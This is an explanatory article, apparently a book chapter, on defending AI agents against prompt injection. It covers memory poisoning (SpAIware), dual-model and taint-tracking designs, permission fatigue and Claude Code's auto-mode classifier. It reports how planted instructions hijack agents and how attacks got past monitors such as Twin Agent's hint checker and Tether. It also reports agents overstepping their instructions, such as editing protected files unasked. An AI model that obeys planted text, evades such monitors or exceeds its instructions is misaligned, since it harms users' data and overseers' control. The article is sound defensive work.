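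An agent's memory can also hold untrusted text. In a 2024 attack called SpAIware, a document or web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction, which made ChatGPT leak the user's messages through image URLs. Dongol traces the failure to treating the memory as a trusted part of each new session.

For some tasks, the software can withhold free text from the agent and pass on the rest. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking assistant that looks for gaps in a calendar. Limiting the assistant to its user's own permissions protects other people's calendars, but other people can still plant instructions in the events they create. The paper suggests withholding the event descriptions. The assistant can still find a free afternoon from the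 event times.

### Splitting the work between two models

Many tasks depend on the content of untrusted text. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models for these tasks. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

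If Ruth asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to Ruth. Instructions hidden in the email could distort the summary, but they never reach the model that can send mail.

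Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model defeats it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so instructions planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without having read the planted instructions.

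The researchers' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a short program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from, so it can hold an email to an address taken from the notes until the user approves it. The researchers acknowledge that writing and maintaining the rules for these checks is a burden.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included both designs among six patterns for building agents. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one pattern, a separate model reads each file in a folder and reports only whether it is an invoice. Another model then emails the invoices to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, as a fake invoice could, but it can't affect the other files.

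### The quarantined reader in L3M

Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent has permission to change the project's code, so it must not read the reports itself. The work proceeds as follows:

1. The agent calls a small program, which fetches the report.
2. The program starts a new model session, the reader, with no network access and no access to the project's files.
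3. The program gives the reader the report and asks whether it describes a regression in the parser (a fault in a part of the software that used to work).
4. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear" as a reply. It converts anything else into "unclear", including a crash or a timeout.
5. The program passes that one word to the agent and discards the reader.

A planted instruction may take over the reader completely, but the reader has nothing to steal and no tools to misuse. The attacker can influence the agent only by changing which of the three words it receives.

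Information theory gives a limit on that influence. Let X be the report, W the word and A whatever the agent does next. Because A depends on X only through W, A can't carry more information about X than W does:

I(X; A) ≤ H(W) ≤ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

Here I(X; A) is the information that the agent's behaviour carries about the report, and H(W) is the average information in the word. H(W) is greatest when all three words are equally likely. Each then has a probability of 1/3, so

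H(W) = −3 × (1/3) × log₂(1/3) = log₂ 3

The limit applies to each call, so an attacker who wrote ten reports could influence ten replies, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, or about 15.8 bits. But each reply the agent receives would still be only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

The limit assumes that the agent learns nothing else from the call, such as how long it took. It also assumes that the agent doesn't open the report itself, but L3M doesn't require developers to use the reader.

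A similar calculation gives an upper bound on how much private data can leave. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that knows a project's secrets but has no network access, and a researcher agent that can search the web but knows nothing about the project. The private agent sends the researcher a question. If every question is padded to exactly *k* bytes and the agents have no other way to communicate, each question can carry out at most 8*k* bits of private data, however many web pages the researcher visits. For a 100-byte question the limit is 800 bits, which is far smaller than a codebase but enough for several passwords. L3M does not yet enforce this limit.

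### Passing more than one word

A single word may be enough to sort a bug report, but fixing the bug takes more detail. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reader pass numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. Their bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, the numbers of the suspect files and the relevant lines, but none of the reporter's words. They also limit the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a message.

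*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text but keeps it short. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and follows the work of a Safe Agent, which has the permissions. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters (200 in one set of tests). The hints can be short because they only need to add what the Safe Agent has not already seen. A separate model checks each hint for injections.

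The table compares how each design and an undefended agent performed against ready-made attacks on the same tasks. Jacob and colleagues ran the tests of numbers and fixed choices, and Hu and colleagues ran the rest.

| What reaches the agent with permissions | Task and model | Tasks completed, undefended → defended | Successful attacks, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Numbers and fixed choices | Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
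| Numbers and fixed choices | Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Numbers and fixed choices | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
| Twin Agent's hints | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |
| Twin Agent's hints | AgentDojo (office, travel and banking), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| CaMeL's plan, with no untrusted text | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0% |
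| Twin Agent's hints | Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 10.0% → 3.3% |
| Twin Agent's hints | Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% → 93.3% | 26.7% → 3.3% |

The two bug-fixing tests used different selections of tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large. Replacing the report with numbers lost about a third of the fixes, whereas Twin Agent lost none. When Hu and colleagues let nothing through, the agent fixed no bugs. They also gave CaMeL fewer attempts at each plan than usual, but its original developers reported only about 35% success on AgentDojo. Twin Agent roughly doubled the price of each bug fix, and its success rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

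Twin Agent's security depends on how well the Safe Agent resists short injections. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so a 100-character hint can carry up to

100 × log₂ 95 ≈ 657 bits

This is more than 400 times the limit for L3M's one-word reply, and the Explore Agent can send another hint at the next step. Ordinary English carries much less information per character, but 100 characters is still plenty to give an instruction to delete a file.

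Hu and colleagues therefore designed an attack specifically for Twin Agent. They used another model to refine hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to do harm, then planted instructions in the bug reports for the Explore Agent to copy those hints. When tested separately, the Explore Agent copied them every time. In full runs, at least one malicious hint got past the checking model in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 (4.7% of all tasks).

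Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, and none of the attacks succeeded again. They conclude that success was partly due to chance, so the true rate may be below 4.7%. An attacker who can file many reports could still succeed eventually. They didn't test attacks that adapt over several turns, because of the expense, and they offer no formal guarantee.

Under the trifecta and the Rule of Two, Twin Agent's Safe Agent is still exposed to untrusted content because an attacker can write the words it reads. The agent in L3M receives only words that its developer chose. Arguably, L3M's reader removes this exposure, while Twin Agent only reduces the risk from it.

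### What a wrong answer can do

Eisenach and colleagues note that a quarantined reader can still give the wrong answer. For example, an attacker who wants a fault to stay unfixed could plant text that makes the reader answer "no", and the agent would ignore a genuine report. The calculation in bits doesn't measure this harm.

Combining separate readings can limit the influence of any one hostile text. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent has a reader score each product review from 0 to 10, and the agent uses the median. One hostile review barely moves the result, but someone who writes most of the reviews can still control it. When a reader scores each job application separately, a candidate can inflate their own score but can't lower anyone else's.

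The reader should not see private data alongside the untrusted text. Dongol analyses a reader that receives a user's private notes and a stranger's email, then drafts a reply. Instructions planted in the email can make the reader quote the notes in its draft, which the privileged model then sends without detecting the leak. Limiting the reader to a narrow reply, such as "yes" or "no", reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. If the agent sends the stranger a different message for each answer, the reader can choose its answer based on the notes and reveal one bit of them.

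The safest questions are those where a wrong answer gives the attacker nothing they couldn't get by asking honestly. Suppose Ruth's assistant has a reader check whether an email asks to join a walk, and sends the club's standard leaflet if the answer is "yes". A stranger who forces a "yes" only gets a leaflet that anyone can have. But if the question is whether a member is owed a refund, a forced "yes" costs the club money. Ruth should have software check the payment records instead, or approve each refund herself.

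Some jobs can't be reduced to such questions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that two-model designs have no solution when the untrusted text contains the steps to follow. If Ruth asks an agent to follow an installation guide she found online, the model that chooses the actions has to know what the guide says.

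## Software that enforces the limit during a session

A job that can't be split between two models may still need only two of the three properties, even if the agent's tools could provide all three. Software can record which properties a session has used and block any call that would add the third.

Enforcing the limit during a session is more permissive than a rule about which tools an agent may have. Ruth could connect a web reader, her club's records and a noticeboard tool to the same assistant, as long as no session used all three.

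### Three flags

The simplest program of this kind keeps three flags for each session: one for untrusted content, one for private data and one for an outbound channel. All three are off when the session starts. Whoever sets up the program labels each tool with the flags it turns on. Before each tool call, the program checks whether the call would leave all three flags on. If so, it blocks the call. Otherwise it lets the call run and turns on the flags for that tool. It never turns a flag off, because what the model has read stays in the context window.

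A group of programmers who had read Willison's post released a working version, OpenEdison, in September 2025. One of them, 76SlashDolphin (2025), describes it in *Show HN* as a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. It labels the tools, blocks the step that would complete the trifecta, and has the model warn the user.

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to prepare Saturday's walk. The assistant's web reader opens only pages she has named, so the program doesn't count it as an outbound channel.

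| Step | What the assistant does | Property used | Flags on afterwards |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the route notes Ruth has published | None | None |
| 2 | Opens a weather site | Untrusted content | Untrusted content |
| 3 | Calculates when the walk will end | None | Untrusted content |
| 4 | Reads the members' list to see who can offer lifts | Private data | Untrusted content, private data |
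| 5 | Shows Ruth the drivers' names as plain text | None | Untrusted content, private data |
| 6 | Posts the meeting time and place on the public noticeboard | Outbound channel | Blocked |

The notice in step 6 is harmless because it contains only a time and a place. But the program checks only the flags, so it would block this notice just as it would block one full of members' phone numbers. If the weather site had contained planted instructions, the block might have prevented a leak.

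The assistant could post the notice before it opens the members' list. The program would allow the notice but then block the list, because reading it would turn on the third flag. This second block is unnecessary, because a notice that has already been posted can't contain data the assistant reads later.

Edison Watch's *OpenEdison* describes a narrower block that avoids this problem by stopping an outbound call only if the session has already accessed both untrusted content and private data. Ruth's assistant could then post the notice, read the list and show her the drivers, but it couldn't post anything else. In effect, the software makes Meta's one-way switch automatically.

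The new order works only because the notice doesn't depend on the list. If the meeting place depended on how many members could drive, the assistant would have to read the list first, and the program would block the notice. Edison Watch, which also sells a commercial product for companies, acknowledges that its simple algorithm can be restrictive and that it requires people to intervene too often.

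One label per tool is also too crude for some tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a gateway that would stop the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub's server. But the same GitHub tool reads files from public and private repositories, so either the tool must report which kind of repository it has just read from, or the server must offer a separate tool for each.

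Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental setting that makes GitHub's server label results from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and results from private ones "private" and "trusted". GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental feature that combines these labels into one for the whole context window. After reading a public issue and a private file, the agent can't post publicly without approval. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption. The feature doesn't yet cover every GitHub tool or any other company's server.

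### Banned pairs of permissions

A company can also remove dangerous combinations before the agent starts work. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes to choose an agent's permissions for each task in three stages:

1. The software looks up the most that an agent in the user's department may have.
2. A classifier, separate from the agent, reads the user's request and keeps only the permissions that the task seems to need.
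3. A fixed rule removes banned combinations. If the agent would be able to read the company database, it loses the permissions to send external email and make web requests.

A planted instruction that gets into the request may fool the classifier, but it can't change the department's limit or the ban. The ban also doesn't require untrusted content to be labeled, because it assumes that any agent might read some. It is stricter than the three flags, which let an agent email database records to an outsider if it has read nothing untrusted during the session. The ban would therefore also prevent some accidental leaks.

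Banning the pairs that Noyan names would still let an agent read a mailbox and send external email, which is enough for the full trifecta. A list of banned pairs also can't express the trifecta exactly, because each pair of properties is acceptable without the third.

Noyan has not yet tested the ban or trained the classifier. The results concern its training data, 600 work requests at a fictional company with six departments. A language model labelled each request with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. One reviewer independently labelled 60 of the requests and chose exactly the same permissions for 68.3% of them. After the reviewer reconsidered the disagreements, the model's labels were fully correct for 85.0% of the 60. In most of its remaining errors, the model left out a permission that the request needed.

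The requests also exposed faults in the company's rules. In 46 cases, a plausible request needed a permission that the department didn't have. Noyan revised the rules and generated the requests again, which left three such cases. One revision let data analysts make web requests to add live figures to their reports. But the ban would remove that permission whenever the report also used the database. Noyan acknowledges a similar problem for companies that use web requests to connect their internal systems. A ban that ignores where a request is going would break those connections.

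In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much such rules can forbid. They wrote 16 security policies for a catalogue of 32 tools and checked which policies could go together. In the default mode, every tool in a session needs clearance for the most sensitive data that any of them handles. This ruled out 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser mode drops the clearance requirement but still keeps confidential data away from tools that can send it outside. It ruled out 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three.

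These percentages are based on all possible combinations, including many that nobody would want, so they don't measure how much useful work the rules prevent. But they suggest that a company checking tools only by their highest sensitivity level will soon need exceptions.

### Labels that follow the data

Making an exception to a strict limit can let data leak, as a small pilot in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) showed. A strict sandbox prevented harm in all 14 attack runs, but it also blocked uploads that two of the eight harmless runs needed. Opening a controlled channel for uploads let those two runs work, but sensitive data then leaked in both attack runs that used the channel. Adding a search of outgoing text for complete lines of sensitive material stopped those leaks and still allowed all the harmless work. An agent that reworded or encoded the data would probably get past such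 a search.

Taint tracking avoids that weakness by tracking where data came from, regardless of how it is worded. The software labels each piece of data, gives anything derived from it a label at least as strict, and checks the labels before the agent acts.

Microsoft gives an example with no attacker in it. A user named Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet. Each email's label lists the people who may read it, and a reply based on both emails may go only to people on both lists:

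{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

So the agent can't send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, he would be on both lists and the agent could send the reply.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, apply taint tracking to agents that run commands on a computer. Their system, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, gives every file one of four confidentiality labels, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The context window has a label too. In simplified form, the rules are:

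- If the agent copies a file, the copy gets the original's label.
- If the model reads a file, the context gets the stricter of its own label and the file's.
- If the model writes to a file, the file gets the stricter of its own label and the context's.
- The agent may upload a file to an unapproved site only if both the file and the context are Public.

Suppose an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not send out the company's server inventory. Tether allows the agent to upload the report because the report is Public. The agent then overwrites the report with the inventory, which makes the report Sensitive. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks it. A filter that checked only the command would have to treat both uploads the same way.

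A command's effects are hard to predict from its text, because one short line can start a program that opens many files. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds back any network traffic. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

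A second label records whether data is trusted. Once the model has read something untrusted, the policy used in the tests stops the agent from gaining administrator powers or changing most protected files. Tether can therefore prevent some of the harmful changes that Meta includes in [C], as well as data theft.

### Why labels block fewer harmless actions

Labels allow more than flags because using private data affects only what comes from that data. Ruth's assistant could run a program that picks out the drivers from the members' list and saves their names to a new file, which Ruth opens herself. That file would be Sensitive, but the model wouldn't have read the names, so the context would stay Public and the assistant could still post the notice on the public board. The three-flag program would block the notice because the session had touched both the weather site and the members' list.

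The advantage disappears once the model reads the list itself. The context then becomes Sensitive, and so does everything the model writes afterward, because no software can determine which words in the context influenced which words in the notice. An agent benefits from labels only if it handles some private data without reading it, much as the privileged model does in the split-agent designs.

More precise labels also create more chances for error. *AgentKernel* (2026), which applies labels to an agent's memory, describes a single label for a whole session as sound but unusable, because one web excerpt would make most of the memory inaccessible. It labels each memory separately instead. The software must then identify which sources a memory came from, and an attacker could write text that makes it identify the wrong ones, which can't happen with a single label for the session.

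When Tether is uncertain, it assumes the worst. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. This causes false alarms, but they were uncommon when Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model, in this case Claude Sonnet 5, reviews the agent's commands.

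| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| The same mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in 7 it had contacted a site that the task didn't mention. A cautious user might have wanted to know about these actions. The other 17 came from commands that opened secret files incidentally, for example by searching the whole disk for a word. Tether treated the model as having read the secrets and blocked its later actions.

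The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether can trace. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but can't trace in detail. They also left out attacks that break no rule about data, such as making a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other need a model to judge the content.

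The false-alarm rate is probably optimistic as well. Sistla and colleagues tested drafts of their 24 rules on the benchmark runs and revised them until they no longer blocked too much harmless work. A company would have to write rules for its own systems and probably see more false alarms at first.

Computer-checked formal proofs show that the finished rules achieve certain goals, such as keeping Secret files on local machines. The proofs assume that Tether correctly interprets what each command did. Early versions sometimes got this wrong, and an AI agent instructed to get past the monitor succeeded in 40% of its attempts. After two rounds of repairs, none of its attempts succeeded.

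### Filtering what the agent receives

If a secret never enters the context window, the software doesn't have to track it there. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a filter they built between an agent and a company's services. The data owner limits what any agent may do, and an agent's builder can tighten those limits but not loosen them. The filter can refuse a request, hold it for approval or narrow it to certain records. It can also remove fields, such as email addresses, from the reply before the agent receives it.

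The researchers work for Redpanda, which sells related software. They tested a simplified version on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, a similar system, filled with invented records. They ran 3,621 trials across all comparisons, using four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, every agent had the same six written rules about handling data, and some also had the filter.

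| Outcome | Written rules only | Rules and filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context window | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent made a forbidden change | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The drop in failures from 57.6% to 0.2% is mostly a drop in exposure. Without the filter, the agents often received data they shouldn't have seen but rarely repeated it in their answers. This exposure still matters because an attacker who hijacks an agent can steal whatever is in its context window.

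Completed work fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but an agent that was correctly stopped counted as failing to do what the user asked. The filter was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. On the 54 tasks where it was supposed to let the agent work with reduced access, the agents succeeded 71.7% of the time. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to show how often the filter would get in the way of ordinary work.

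Millstone and colleagues also measured how often an agent finished the permitted work without any failure or disclosure. The filter raised this rate by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2), even though agents completed fewer requests overall. The estimate weights each type of scenario equally and relies on a language model to judge the answers. With a second model as the judge, the gain was 19.1 points.

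When another model reviewed the answers of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the failure rate was still 58.6%, because the reviewer saw each answer only after the agent had received the data and made any changes. With the filter, these agents had no failures.

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full filter, the agent's answer still included a protected email address. The agent had never received the address, but had worked it out from the person's name and the company's usual email format.

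In another trial, the agent searched for records whose hidden email field contained certain words. The filter removed the addresses from the results but still reported how many records matched, so the agent learned what some of the addresses contained. If each search halves the number of possibilities, ten searches are enough to pick out one person in a thousand, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups, or limiting the number of searches, but they tested none of these. Banning all searches of hidden fields would break legitimate rules that use those fields to determine which records an agent may see.

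A filter of this kind needs a description of what each field contains, and few tools provide one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, in which only 234 described the structure of their results. For the rest, someone would have to write a description and update it whenever the tool changed.

### Taint tracking and the Rule of Two

Some programmers complained that the Rule of Two added nothing to taint tracking, which dates from the 1970s and is more general. They have a point, since the three flags are a crude form of taint tracking that uses one set of labels for the whole session.

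Labels can also handle notes that one session saves and a later one reads, a case the Rule of Two leaves to the developer. If the notes keep their label, nobody has to remember that they came from a stranger's web page. Qu and colleagues require a secure agent's taint marks to persist from one session to the next.

Taint tracking only records where data has been, so it needs a policy about which flows to block. The trifecta and the Rule of Two provide one. Microsoft's experimental feature uses labels to stop an agent from completing the trifecta. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a similar "toxic flow" policy, which lets an agent read any file but blocks it from sending email if both untrusted and sensitive data have entered its context.

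A developer can apply the Rule of Two without tracking software by leaving out the tool that sends email, and nobody then has to label data or maintain rules. Taint tracking takes more work and can slow an agent down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that existing methods often add too much delay for agents that must respond quickly. It also calls for better rules about when software may safely relax a label.

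For an agent with a narrow job, such as summarising Ruth's email, removing a property takes less work than taint tracking, and fewer things can go wrong. Taint tracking is worth the effort for an agent that works on many files over a long session, because three flags would soon block most of what it tries to send.

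## Supervising an agent that has all three properties

Suppose Ruth wants Marvin to read every email, search her old mail and send replies by itself. Marvin would then have all three properties, and Meta's rule would allow this only with human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Ruth could approve each action herself, or a second model could check the actions for her. Meta's rule would also let her rely on Marvin's own model to refuse planted instructions, but only once models can do so reliably.

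### Approval fatigue

For a long time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click through so many of these prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026, users were accepting 93% of the prompts.

By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve. Some of those rejections were probably about quality, not safety, but they suggest that people read a plan more closely than yet another command.

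About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent acted without any prompt, a setting people choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

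Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit. The study also warns against software that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference, since people may click "allow" out of habit or because they have a deadline.

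### People and a model review the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

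Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed about the same. The drop among testers is most likely due to fatigue, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

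The study probably understates how well people supervise agents in their own work, since the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose. But the test was also easier than a real attack can be, because the command was clearly dangerous and a hijacked agent can ask for something that looks routine.

People did better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants came from outside the software industry and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Most of them approved one that many people would find helpful, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding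 that call, they approved 32%.

That is still far better than the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. The two studies differ in many ways. Yan's had only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless.

Yan also tried two ways to reduce the number of prompts. In one, a model allowed eight of the routine actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that overstepped. Users approved those seven 46% of the time. In the other, users set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overstepping actions referred to them. A model that flags every bad action therefore gives limited protection if the user who decides tends to say yes.

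### Prompts that show the consequence

Some harmful approval requests look harmless even to an attentive reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check some supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the raw rows the user wanted withheld.

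Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
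| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the last version, the reviewer in the invoice example would read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. To show this, software has to track where each file's contents came from, much as Tether does.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the last two versions plausibly ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, the two versions did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

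Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, so people would soon start skimming. Because half the requests in the study were harmful, the volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious. Someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably do worse than 24%.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of the user's clicks with two automated checks. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

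1. When Claude fetches a web page, opens a file or runs a tool, a scanner looks for planted instructions in the result. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for Claude.
2. Claude can read files and edit those in its project folder without review.
3. Other actions, including web requests and most shell commands, go to a second model, the classifier. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass decides whether to block it.
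4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to take over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not the tool results or Claude's explanations. This prevents text planted in a tool result from reaching the classifier directly, and prevents a hijacked Claude's explanations from influencing it. But without the tool results, the classifier can't always determine where a value in a tool call came from.

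In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, so it interrupted little legitimate work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

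Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the classifier didn't improve just by memorising them.

Auto mode also catches leaks that involve no attacker. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, and auto mode blocked its attempt to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

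Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. So many people who have never heard of the Rule of Two now use its exception for supervised agents, with a model as the supervisor.

### No successes in 720 attempts

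The strongest evidence for this arrangement comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see beforehand, that used planted text to try to get a coding agent to do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data or committing fraud. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. According to Willison, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote on Twitter that Anthropic should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

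The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex with its own automatic reviewer, and 19.03% of the time when the model had full access. The zero success rate against Claude therefore can't simply mean that the attacks were broken or never reached the model. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, so the Codex result may already have been out of date.

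The test doesn't show much about auto mode itself, though, because the models refused almost everything on their own and left auto mode almost nothing to stop. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

Trajectory Labs also refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them unchanged on the newer ones. But a real attacker could buy a subscription and revise a message until it got past auto mode.

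Even for attacks of this fixed kind, zero successes is compatible with a success rate above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence. For *n* = 720, *p* is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same planted text, so they may be closer to one independent attempt than to ten. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, *n* = 72 and *p* is about 4%. The right figure for each model is probably between the two.

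### When attackers can revise their attacks

Earlier defences also had excellent results until someone seriously attacked them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Willison concluded in November 2025 that reliable defences were unlikely to arrive soon. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's main authors, also contributed to Anthropic's August announcement, so the company was well aware of the problem.

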